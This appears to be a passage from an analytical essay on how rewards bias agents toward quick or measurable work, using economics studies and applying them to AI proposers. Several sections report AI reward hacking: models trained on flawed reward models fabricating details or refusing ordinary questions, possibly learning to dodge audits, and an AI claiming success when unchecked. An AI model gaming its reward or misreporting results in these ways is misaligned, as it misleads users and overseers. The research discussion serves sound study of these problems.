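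FAS 123-R, an accounting rule adopted in 2004, created something closer to an experiment. It made US companies record stock options as a cost, including options from earlier years that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge on old options by letting them vest early. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), studied 723 companies that did so. Early vesting cut their chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options by 78 percent. The rule took effect with each company's first financial year starting after June 15, 2005, so the date depended on its accounting calendar. Companies whose financial years ended between June and December mostly sped up vesting in 2005, and the others mostly in 2006.

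Ladika and Sautner found that investment fell by $14 million at the median company in the year each group sped up vesting. Profits and share prices then rose for a while, and over the next year the chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the shares they received. The companies chose whether to speed up vesting, so only the timing was close to random. But it is hard to think of another reason investment would fall a year earlier at companies whose financial year happens to end in December.

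Neither study can show that the lost investment was worth making. Takeovers and share buybacks are easier to judge, because later shareholder returns give some idea of whether the company paid too much. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting raised the chance of announcing a takeover in a given quarter by 0.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 15.8 percent. More vesting was also associated with annualized returns that were 1.47 percentage points higher in the two quarters around the announcement, then 0.37 to 0.79 points lower in each of the next four years, although the difference in the second year was not statistically significant. Buybacks followed a similar pattern over two years.

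One of their examples is Bazaarvoice, which bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. The share price rose above $20, and Bazaarvoice's officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Justice Department sued to protect competition. Bazaarvoice had to give up PowerReviews, and its share price fell below $7.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the United States usually has to show that patients live longer with it. A trial can show this fairly quickly if most patients die within a year or two, but it takes much longer if most live for ten years. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, used this difference to test whether delay discourages research.

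One example compares two prostate cancer trials. In the first, researchers followed patients whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body for a median of about 13 months, and the trial took 3 years. In the second, the cancer had not spread, the median follow-up was about 9 years, and the trial took 18 years. A private company funded the shorter trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, funded the longer one.

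For the main analysis, Budish and colleagues combined survival data with a register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. The pattern is striking.

| Aim of the trial | Share of patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has returned | Very low | More than 17,000 |
| Treat cancer that has spread widely | About 10 percent | Nearly 12,000 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50 percent | About 10,000 |
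| Treat cancer that has not spread | About 70 percent | Just over 6,000 |
| Prevent cancer | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

They then compared 201 groups of patients, mostly defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost to the cancer made little difference.

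This doesn't show that delay is the cause, because early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients might want drugs for them less. To check, the researchers looked at leukemias and lymphomas, which are cancers of the blood and lymph system. Regulators accept early endpoints for these diseases, such as blood cell counts, so a company can show that a drug works without waiting to see how long patients live. Among these cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials, as it should have if early cancers were simply a worse target for research.

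These blood cancers had on average about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate. The gap was close to zero for cancers that kill quickly, and it grew with survival time. This makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study, because then the quickly fatal ones should also have had more trials. The researchers estimate that shortening the delay by one year increases research by 7 to 23 percent.

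Early endpoints help patients only if they predict survival, and some may not. For example, levels of the protein PSA are related to the extent of prostate cancer, but PSA doesn't drive the disease, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. The extra research on blood cancers does seem to have helped. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, especially where patients already lived longer.

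Even if delay reduces research, that need not be a distortion, because patients also benefit from getting a drug sooner. A government acting entirely in their interest would favor quick projects to some extent. The researchers therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. For each 10-point rise in the five-year survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent, and the number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4 percent. Almost all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder were publicly funded.

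The comparison is useful but rough, since funding information was missing for about half of the trials. Public funders may also have picked slow projects because companies had neglected them. In that case, the comparison overstates how far companies depart from what a government would choose if it funded everything.

Cancer prevention fits the same account. US regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer, and every approval relied on an early endpoint or a publicly funded trial. The companies behind the cervical cancer vaccines could show that fewer people caught the virus that causes the disease, without waiting to see whether fewer developed cancer. Tamoxifen was already a cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed that it could also prevent breast cancer in people at high risk.

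Budish and colleagues cannot determine how much of this comes from short-termism and how much from patents. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file before trials begin. A 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, while an 18-year trial leaves 2. A company would therefore prefer the shorter trial even if its managers cared about the future as much as society does.

Their formulas show why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose society gives each year of a drug's use 5 percent less weight than the year before. A company that used the same weights and held a 20-year patent would profit from 58 percent of the drug's useful life after a 3-year trial, but from only 10 percent after an 18-year trial. If patents never expired but the company was impatient and reduced the weight by a further 5 percent a year, the same calculation would give 44 and 20 percent.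 The slow drug does much worse in both cases, so a count of trials can't distinguish the effect of patent expiry from that of impatience.

The distinction between expiring patents and impatience matters less for rewards in general than for patent law. An expiring patent is a cut-off and impatience is a form of discounting, so both mechanisms would also affect a proposer's score. They have different remedies, though, since starting the patent when the drug goes on sale would remove the cut-off problem without reducing impatience.

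The study also estimates that if survival for other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers, the five-year survival rate would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, adding about 1.07 years of life per patient. For everyone diagnosed with cancer in the United States in 2003, that comes to 890,000 years. This total is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70,000 to 1.7 million years at the study's value of $100,000 per year of life. The figure also doesn't measure the distortion, because part of the gain would come from getting good drugs sooner, which even an ideal research funder would want.

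### Why the economy as a whole can look healthy

Critics have warned since at least 1979 that US companies neglect the future. Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that decades of neglect should have pushed corporate profits down by then, but they were close to a postwar high as a share of the economy.

Kaplan also argues that if large companies kept passing up good slow projects, venture capital funds, which back young companies for ten years or more, should have made unusually high returns by funding them. Funds started between 1988 and 1998 returned over 1.3 times what the same money would have earned in large US companies' shares. But funds from 1999 to 2002 did worse than the market, and those from 2003 to 2008 did only modestly better. Kaplan concedes that private equity funds, which buy whole companies, may have found neglected opportunities until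 about 2005.

Kaplan's argument from share prices is weaker. Investors were paying 28.7 times average past profits for US shares, against a historical median of 16.1, and Kaplan infers that they did not expect slow growth. But by Kaplan's own figures, real interest rates had fallen by perhaps 3 percentage points since the early 1980s, enough to explain the whole increase. Kaplan replies that very low interest rates have usually gone with lower share prices relative to profits, so the matter is not settled. The individual cases are more persuasive. Investors valued Amazon highly through years of losses, and only 4 percent of the more than 180 biotechnology companies that went public between 2013 and 2016 were profitable.

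The legal scholar Mark Roe makes a similar case from investment figures. In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism*, Roe (2021) accepts that US companies' investment in equipment and other physical assets has declined since the late 1970s, but doubts that stock market short-termism is the cause. Roe (2022), in *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact*, says that research spending, by contrast, has grown faster than the economy, so the question is whether it has grown fast enough.

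*Stock Market Short-Termism* (Roe, 2022) reviews the research and finds no consensus. Most studies test whether a particular pressure, such as early vesting, makes some companies more short-term than others. Roe's more important point is that such an effect need not add up to a problem for the whole economy, because a competitor or a start-up may pick up a good project that another company drops. The pressure from vesting was also often absent, since the chief executive had nothing vesting in 62 percent of the quarters that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen studied.

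That reply works only if somebody else can profit from the project. Every drug company gets the same 20-year patent term, so if a cancer prevention drug takes too long to test for one company to profit, the others have the same problem. Only a funder that doesn't depend on the patent, such as the National Cancer Institute, has much reason to pay for the trial.

Total spending can also grow while the choice of projects gets worse. Suppose an industry's research budget rises from 100 to 150 while its spending on slow projects falls from 10 to 6. The cancer study looks for this kind of change, which an economy-wide total can't reveal.

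Profits also leave out part of the loss. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug companies capture only about 2 to 20 percent of the value of their innovations. When a drug that would prevent cancer is never developed, most of the harm therefore falls on people who get cancer, and little of it would appear in anyone's accounts. Healthy profits are good evidence that shareholders have not suffered much, but patients could still have suffered a great deal.

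Roe (2022), in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, argues that making investors more patient would do little about climate change, because even a patient polluter can ignore damage that falls on other people. In Project Syndicate, Roe therefore recommends measures such as carbon taxes, which put the cost on the polluter.

### What carries over to AI proposers

AI proposers resemble the drug companies more than the chief executives. A drug company favors drugs it can develop quickly because patents protect its sales for only a limited time, whatever its managers feel about risk or their careers. A city that scores plans on one year of results gives an AI proposer the same incentive. The blood cancer example also suggests that the pull toward quick projects weakens when there is an early sign of success that reliably predicts the later result.

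Managers in Stein's model keep borrowing from future earnings even though investors already expect it. A similar problem would arise if a city knew its proposers exaggerate early benefits and subtracted 3 points from every plan's score to correct for this. The average score may then be accurate, but a plan that looked 5 points better than its rival still does, so training that reinforces the higher-scoring plan will keep favoring it.

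Other parts of the evidence depend on what managers want for themselves. Chief executives sell shares when they vest partly to avoid having all their wealth in one company and partly to pay tax. An AI proposer has no savings to spread and no tax bill. It has no household to protect from a bad year either, so any caution about uncertain plans would have to come from its training.

Managers also have reasons for restraint that a proposer may lack. The average chief executive in the 2016 vesting study had about $5.7 million in unvested shares and options, compared with $0.8 million vesting in a given quarter, and so stood to lose a lot if the company later did badly. The link between vesting and investment cuts was generally weaker for younger chief executives, who have longer careers ahead. A proposer whose reward ends after one year has no comparable stake in later results, and a model that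 its developer will soon retire has no career that poor results could damage.

The biggest difference is the share price, which reflects investors' forecast of all later profits. A manager who starts a visibly good twenty-year project can therefore gain from it the same day, as Amazon's early shareholders did. The city's one-year clinic score includes no such forecast, so in this respect a proposer probably has a stronger incentive than a manager to choose quick plans.

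In Stein's model, investors treat a good year as a sign of more to come. A simple score, on the other hand, does not reproduce this effect unless the city also uses early results to decide which proposers to keep. A high first-year score would then help a proposer beyond the points themselves, because the city would also take it as evidence of skill.

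## How rewards steer plans toward what a metric counts

Even if every effect of a plan arrived within a year, the city's score could still favor the wrong plans, because it records only some effects. A proposer can raise the score by improving the effects it records and neglecting the rest. Economists modeled this problem among employees in the early 1990s, and researchers have recently adapted the model to AI.

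### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Both sides could be right, because a reward changes which tasks people work on as well as how hard they work.

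In a simple version of the model, an agent divides effort between a task the principal can measure imperfectly and one the principal can't measure at all. The principal pays a fixed amount plus α for each unit of measured performance. The agent adds effort to the measured task until one more unit would cost the agent α. If the tasks compete for the agent's attention, extra work on the measured task makes the other more costly, so the agent does less of it.

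The best reward rate allows for that loss:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + kσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the cost of another unit rises as the agent does more of each task, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises that cost for the other. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort, so the numerator is the value gained on the measured task minus the value lost on the unmeasured one.

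In the denominator, σ² is the variance of the measurement error and k is how strongly the agent dislikes risk. Workers who dislike risk want compensation when luck affects their pay, so the best reward is weaker when the measurement is noisier. If the principal can measure several tasks and no task affects another's cost, the best rate for each is B/(1 + kσ²C), using that task's own values. Other things being equal, the principal then pays the highest rates for the tasks it measures most precisely.

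For an AI proposer that training hasn't made cautious, k is zero and the denominator is 1. Suppose a unit of effort on either clinics or water quality is worth 1 to the city, which measures only clinics. The best reward rate is 0.5 if each extra unit of effort on clinics displaces half a unit on water, and zero if it displaces a whole unit. The best rate no longer depends on how precise the clinic data is, but it still depends on how much the two tasks compete for effort. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) similarly showed that paying for something other than the principal's real objective generally falls short of the best outcome, even when the agent doesn't mind risk.

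The model can explain why many contracts include no bonus for things that are easy to check. Home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, while homeowners mostly can't. In their example, a job done without care is worthless, and the builder can shift attention freely between care and speed. Any bonus for speed then moves all of the builder's attention to speed, so a fixed fee is better if the builder will do some work without a bonus. They mention a competing explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which makes a deadline unenforceable.

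### Distortion as an angle

In later work, Baker measured the distortion in a metric as an angle. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains the idea with two actions. One unit of the first action adds f₁ to true value and g₁ to the metric, and one unit of the second adds f₂ and g₂. If we draw (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) as arrows on a graph, the angle θ between them shows how far the metric departs from the proportions that the principal wants:

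cos θ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (|f| × |g|)

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. When the actions don't interact and the cost of each is half its square, the best reward rate is (|f|/|g|) × cos θ. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, adds a useful interpretation. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the squared cosine is the share of the best possible surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, that the principal can achieve by rewarding the metric.

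The table applies this to a city whose proposers can work on clinics and on water quality.

| True value of a unit (clinics, water) | Effect on the metric (clinics, water) | Angle | Share of the best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0° | 100% |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 18° | 90% |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 45° | 50% |
| 1, 4 | 1, 0 | 76° | 6% |

In the first case, the city can make up for the missing half by doubling the reward rate. In the last case, the metric doesn't count the more valuable kind of work, so no reward rate can fix the problem.

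A metric can track true value closely and still be a bad basis for rewards. Gibbons gives the example of a company's profits and its share price, which may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the economy. A manager whose pay depends on this year's profits still has a reason to neglect the long term. Similarly, clinic visits rise and residents' health declines in a bad flu year, but the city can't infer from that correlation whether proposers rewarded based on clinic data will suggest good plans.

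Some companies seem to take distortion into account. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of car dealership managers, using data on how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each measure was. It concludes that firms appear to use the best available measure for the most important bonus and add other measures to balance its effects.

### A distortion index for AI systems

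Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. Their main result assumes that work has at least two dimensions of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the AI responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. For AI systems that use tools, they add a fifth assumption, that pairs of tools create further dimensions, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other.

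Each dimension has a true weight w, its importance to the principal, and each measured dimension also has a reward weight r. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives the AI's behavior. The AI then acts as if a measured dimension had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one the weight (1 − λ)w. Dividing these by w gives the *distortion index*:

D = λr/w + (1 − λ) for a measured dimension

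D = 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension

Unmeasured dimensions always have the lowest index. Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions never get more effort than the principal would want and usually get less, which lowers true value.

Suppose a plan has two dimensions, each with a true weight of ½, and the city measures only one, giving it a reward weight of 1. The score drives half of the proposer's behavior, so λ is ½. The proposer therefore acts as if the weights were 0.75 and 0.25, and the index is 1.5 for the measured dimension and 0.5 for the other. If output equals the square root of effort, the proposer divides effort in proportion to the squares of those weights, or 9 to 1. The measured dimension gets 90 percent of the effort instead of 50 percent, and true value falls from 0.707 to 0.632, a loss of about 11 percent.

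The loss is smaller than the change in effort because effort has diminishing returns, so the first 10 percent of effort on the neglected dimension achieves a lot. The result depends heavily on λ.

| λ | Effort on the measured dimension | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 29% |

It also depends on how much the metric leaves out. If only one of ten equally valuable dimensions is measured, and the reward weight and λ stay the same, that dimension gets 93 percent of the effort instead of 10 percent, and the loss is about 45 percent.

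When total effort is fixed, whether a measured dimension gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Its index doesn't have to be above 1, although Wang and Huang state that it does. If the reward weight in the two-dimensional example were only 0.25, half the true weight, the measured dimension's index would be 0.75. It would still get 69 percent of the effort, because the other dimension's index is 0.5.

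Wang and Huang also go too far in concluding that any finite evaluation must cause distortion. They argue that a single score gives feedback on only one dimension, even when the evaluator judges the whole piece of work. But a single score can depend on every kind of quality in the right proportions, and Baker's angle is then zero. The payment rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer analyze, a fixed share of the outcome's total value, also produces a single number. Distortion arises when the number omits something or gives it the wrong weight, which nearly always happens in practice.

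Their result about tools has a similar weakness, because it counts dimensions of quality without considering their importance. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 40 tools create at least 820. A developer who can check five dimensions per tool covers 50 of the 55 but only 200 of the 820. A city plan that combines clinics, schools and water pipes could likewise have more interactions than its evaluators can check. But if most interactions matter little, checking about a quarter of the dimensions may be enough.

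### Effort, training and tasks that help each other

The 11 percent loss assumes that the proposer has a fixed amount of effort. Developers can often buy more computing power. With 25 percent more effort, still split 9 to 1, the distorted proposer would produce as much true value as an undistorted one with the original amount. But more computing power doesn't enlarge the city's budget. If the city can afford only one plan, even a proposer with unlimited effort would earn a higher reward by submitting the reminders.

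Wang and Huang treat λ as given, and suggest estimating it by comparing how an AI behaves with and without evaluation. But training can change it. Højmark and colleagues found that a late checkpoint of o3 responded much more strongly to its beliefs about the grader than an early one did. If training raised λ from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example above, the loss would almost double.

The multitask result reverses when work on one task makes the other easier. For example, an accurate list of residents' addresses helps a city both send appointment reminders and find homes with lead pipes. C₁₂ is then negative, and a stronger reward for the measured task increases effort on both. If each unit of clinic work leads to an extra half unit of work on water, the formula gives a best reward rate of 1.5, compared with 1 when the tasks don't interact.

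Budde calculates the benefit for two tasks that help each other to this degree. In Budde's example, the metric responds to both tasks, but the principal values only one. The principal can achieve three quarters of the best possible surplus, whereas Baker's original measure, which ignores the interaction, gives one half. The figures are the same if the principal values both tasks and the metric records only one. Wang and Huang accept that this kind of overlap reduces the distortion, but they expect some to remain unless the overlap is perfect.

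The tasks have to help each other from the agent's point of view. Clean water and good clinics may be worth more to residents together than separately, but that gives a proposer scored on clinics no reason to work on water. Parts of the same plan can often share work, as with the address list, but whole plans more often compete for the city's one budget.

### Pass-or-fail checks and plans with a crisp finish

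Many rewards depend only on whether a plan met its target, with nothing for coming close and nothing extra for exceeding it. This favors modest targets that a plan will almost certainly meet. Suppose one plan would replace 100 lead pipes within the year, with a 95 percent chance of success, and another would replace 1,000, with a 60 percent chance. If a failed plan still replaces half of its pipes, the plans replace about 98 and 800 pipes on average. But if success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, their expected rewards are 0.95 and 0.60, so the proposer does better with the plan that replaces far fewer pipes.

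Pass-or-fail checks also favor plans with a clear endpoint, where anyone can see that the work is done. An inspector can count new pipes, but safer water for children has no obvious endpoint. The city would have to choose one, such as a 10 percent fall in the average level of lead in children's blood, and a plan that achieved 9 percent would fail. The test may also be inconclusive. If both plans succeed 90 percent of the time, but the inspector can confirm every success with pipes and only 70 percent of the successes with blood lead, their expected scores are 0.90 and 0.63. Waiting longer may not resolve the doubtful cases.

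This assumes that someone other than the proposer reports the result. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models an AI that earns a bonus for claiming success. When nobody checks, the AI always claims success, which would make plans with unclear outcomes more attractive.

Pass-or-fail rewards can also discourage useful work after a plan has met its target. Gibbons notes that if pay depends on passing a threshold, a worker who has passed it has no further incentive to work that year. A proposer would similarly have no reason to include maintenance after the inspector's visit. Gibbons also describes division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. A very good year earned them nothing extra and made the next year's target harder. The managers produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying early for services, at some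 cost to the company.

### What language models learn from flawed reward models

The best test so far of how training on an imperfect score affects a model is in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families with reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which answers are better. They used the average score from two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality, so they could calculate how much of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality.

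After 600 training steps, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in reward was not matched by better quality, depending on the model being trained and the reward model scoring it. That share grew during training, from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600 in one run. Quality stopped improving at about step 370, so nearly all of the later gain in reward came without better quality.

Each model learned to produce whatever its reward model scored too highly. Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama one to answers that looked diligent, such as an explanation of how to look something up. The researchers asked the models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Models trained with the Qwen reward model invented details 97 to 100 percent of the time, up from 83 and 95 percent before training. Those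 trained with the Llama reward model did so only 17 to 30 percent of the time, but they left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

Accuracy on those ordinary questions fell in all four pairings, as the multitask model would predict for a dimension that the score doesn't measure. With the Qwen reward model, the fall was modest, from 41 to 35 percent for one model and from 35 to 30 percent for the other. With the Llama reward model, accuracy fell to 21 and 2 percent, mostly because the models stopped answering. But the models did not become more likely to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion. The reward models neither penalized this habit nor gave it higher scores.

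Better reward models reduced the unbacked share of the gain. In a separate test without further training, the researchers generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The unbacked share was 42 percent with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17 percent with those trained on 80,000.

Wang and colleagues also tested audits. For a random share of answers, they replaced the reward with the true-quality score and penalized the answer if its original reward was much too high. In the main comparison, they varied the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty but kept the product of the two constant. A traditional theory of deterrence predicts that these combinations work equally well. AI judges then compared the trained model's answers with those from before training.

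| Answers audited | Size of fine | How often the judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The researchers attribute this partly to how training works, since a rare but enormous fine lets a few answers dominate an update. A city that carries out only 20 plans a year has a simpler reason to audit often, because auditing 2 percent of them would mean about one audit every two and a half years.

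Targeting audits at suspicious answers, those on which two reward models disagreed, worked about as well per audit as choosing answers at random. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, which may mean that the model was learning to avoid audits, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Two common remedies produced worse answers than using no audits. Judges preferred the trained model only 60.4 percent of the time with a length penalty, and 61.4 percent with the lower of two reward models' scores.

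The study tests learned reward models, which score text as soon as a model writes it, rather than rewards for real-world results. The models were small, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The audits also relied on a true-quality score that was available immediately. A city could pay for a careful evaluation of a few plans each year, but an audit in the first year can't observe how pipes will perform in the twentieth.

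### Weaker rewards and separate jobs

The 1991 model supports using a weaker reward when the measured task draws effort away from something valuable that the principal can't measure. In the example with two equally valuable dimensions, halving the reward weight from 1 to 0.5 reduces the measured dimension's share of effort from 90 to 80 percent and the loss of true value from 11 to 5 percent. But a weaker reward may also reduce total effort, and if effort falls by more than about 11 percent, the city ends up worse off than with the original reward.

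If the tasks don't compete, a weaker reward has no such benefit. In the table of angles, a metric that records only clinics loses half of the possible surplus, but the best reward rate is still 1. Lowering the rate would reduce work on clinics without adding any on water.

For an AI system, the reward has to be weaker relative to other influences on its behavior. If the city only halved every score, the same plan would still score highest. In language-model training, a common counterweight is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Wang and colleagues found that with a very light penalty, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak by the end of training, compared with at most 0.007 under two much heavier penalties. These were single runs, and the declines are small. The penalty also holds back useful changes along with harmful ones.

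Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose giving measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. An employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. Their formal proof assumes that workers dislike risk, so it doesn't carry over to a proposer that is indifferent to risk, but the argument about competing tasks still applies. A city could use one proposer for clinics, rewarded on clinic data, and another for water, with people judging the reasoning in its plans. The city would have to forbid the water proposer from submitting clinic plans and set aside money for each kind of plan. Otherwise, the plans would compete again when the city chose among them.

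The two proposers could be copies of the same model. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) prove that giving copies of a model different rewards and combining their outputs can sometimes produce results that no single reward could. They illustrate this with a simple task in which language models compile reading lists on several topics. They also prove that combining outputs adds nothing unless it does at least one of three things, one of which is covering a wider range of characteristics than any single output does.

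In some work, the part that is easy to measure can't be separated from the rest. Whoever plans a pipe replacement, for example, has to trade the number of pipes replaced, which is easy to count, against the quality of the joints, which may not become apparent for years.

Separating the tasks also leaves a weak incentive for the unmeasured work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, the person with the hard-to-measure tasks gets a lower reward rate and does less work. An AI proposer doesn't slack off in the same way, but training improves its plans less when the reward is weak. The clinic proposer could learn from thousands of scored reminders while the water proposer barely improved.

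## Why benefits and harms spread over many people are missed

The benefits of Plan C, the slightly cleaner air, arrive soon enough to count toward the reward, and clinics even record some of the illnesses that dirty air causes. The plan can still receive no reward, because each resident's gain is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in people's health. Harm can be missed in the same way, so a plan that harms everyone slightly can go unpenalized.

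### How many people a comparison needs

To find out whether a plan works, a city can compare people who received it with people who did not. The number of people it needs depends mainly on *d*, the average effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ anyway. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual formula for the number in each group:

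n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

z₁ is 1.96 if the city accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and z₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (its "power"). The top of the fraction is then about 15.7. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small, requires 15.7/0.04, or about 390 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.01 requires about 157,000 per group. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the required number of people.

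A plan's total benefit is its effect per person multiplied by the number of people it reaches. The table compares an intensive program for a thousand patients with two possible versions of plan C.

| Plan | Effect per person (standard deviations) | People reached | Total effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive program | 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 | 25 |
| Plan C, larger effect | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 157,000 |
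| Plan C, smaller effect | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 15.7 million |

With the larger effect, plan C does more than twelve times as much good as the program, but the city needs about 6,000 times as many people to detect the effect. With the smaller effect, plan C still does more good than the program, but the city doesn't have enough residents to detect the effect.

Spreading a benefit over more people makes it harder to detect, even if everyone who receives it is measured. Suppose the city measures everyone a plan reaches and an equal number of people it does not reach. If the same total benefit is spread over 100 times as many people, each person's share is 100 times smaller, but the larger sample makes the random error in the average only 10 times smaller. The effect is then a tenth as large relative to the error.

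Whether plan C loses its reward depends on how the city treats uncertain results. If the city rewards whatever difference it measures, the reward is right on average, although the noise slows training, as it does with later results. A more cautious city rewards only statistically significant differences, meaning those larger than chance would usually produce. Suppose the city could give the smaller version of plan C to a random half of its million residents and then measure all of them. The typical error would be 0.002 standard deviations, twice the true effect, so the plan would pass the test only about 7 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for a plan with no effect. Any estimate that did pass would be at least 3.9 times the true effect.

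### Advertising experiments with millions of people

Advertisers have much better data than most cities but struggle with the same problem. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 online advertising experiments by large US retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the campaigns. The firms could randomly choose who saw the ads and check what each person then bought. The median campaign reached more than a million people.

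A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25 percent return with a profit margin of 50 percent, the ads had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales were $7 per person, but the standard deviation was $75, because people bought rarely and spent a lot when they did. An increase of 35 cents was only 0.0047 standard deviations. By the formula above, it takes about 720,000 people per group just to show that such a campaign had any effect. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would miss the effect 74 percent of the time.

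Only 10 of the 25 experiments could reliably detect any effect on customers from a campaign that broke even. Only 3 could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from zero, and none could do so for a 10 percent return. The published version, Lewis and Rao (2015), *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, put the median confidence interval for the return at more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign that seemed to earn 20 percent could have lost 30 percent or earned 70 percent. In the earlier version's figures for individual campaigns, the median width is about 100 points for the 19 retail campaigns and about 200 points for all 25.

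These results may not apply to small firms or new products, where an ad can change sales by much more. Lewis and Rao found that similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if feedback was too weak to correct most mistakes. An AI proposer's training could leave mistakes uncorrected too, because the rewards would contain very little information about the effects of plans for benefits like cleaner air.

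### Plans that share the same statistics

An advertiser can choose who sees an ad, and the city could test the reminders in a similar way by leaving out a random half of patients for a few months. But Plan C reaches everyone at once, because the city can't clean the air for only half the people on a street. The city therefore has to compare itself with other cities or with its own past.

Comparing cities requires many of them, however large they are, because people in the same city share the same weather, employers and flu season. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between the places they live in. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, show that each group must have more places than this correlation multiplied by *n*, the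 number of people given by the ordinary formula. If the correlation is 0.01, the larger version of plan C needs more than 1,570 cities in each group (157,000 × 0.01).

Real trials run into this limit too. Hemming and colleagues describe a planned trial of support workers for breastfeeding mothers in a part of England with only 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each group. Detecting a rise in the breastfeeding rate from 40 to 50 percent would take 385 women per group if researchers could assign the women individually. In similar trials, estimates of the correlation between outcomes for women in the same team ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. Twenty teams per group are plenty if the correlation is 0.005, but at 0.07 the trial needs at least 27 per group, however many women each team includes.

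If researchers only compare a city before and after a plan, they credit the plan with the effects of everything else that changed. *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods* gives the example of a new payment system for Irish hospitals. If the hospitals had also adopted a policy of discharging patients earlier, researchers using a before-and-after comparison would attribute the shorter stays to the payment system. To avoid this, they need a comparison group of patients who were subject to the discharge policy but not the payment system.

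The smaller an effect is, the more its measurement is distorted by existing differences between the groups being compared. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an ad pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't see it, that difference would be 600 times the effect of the ad.

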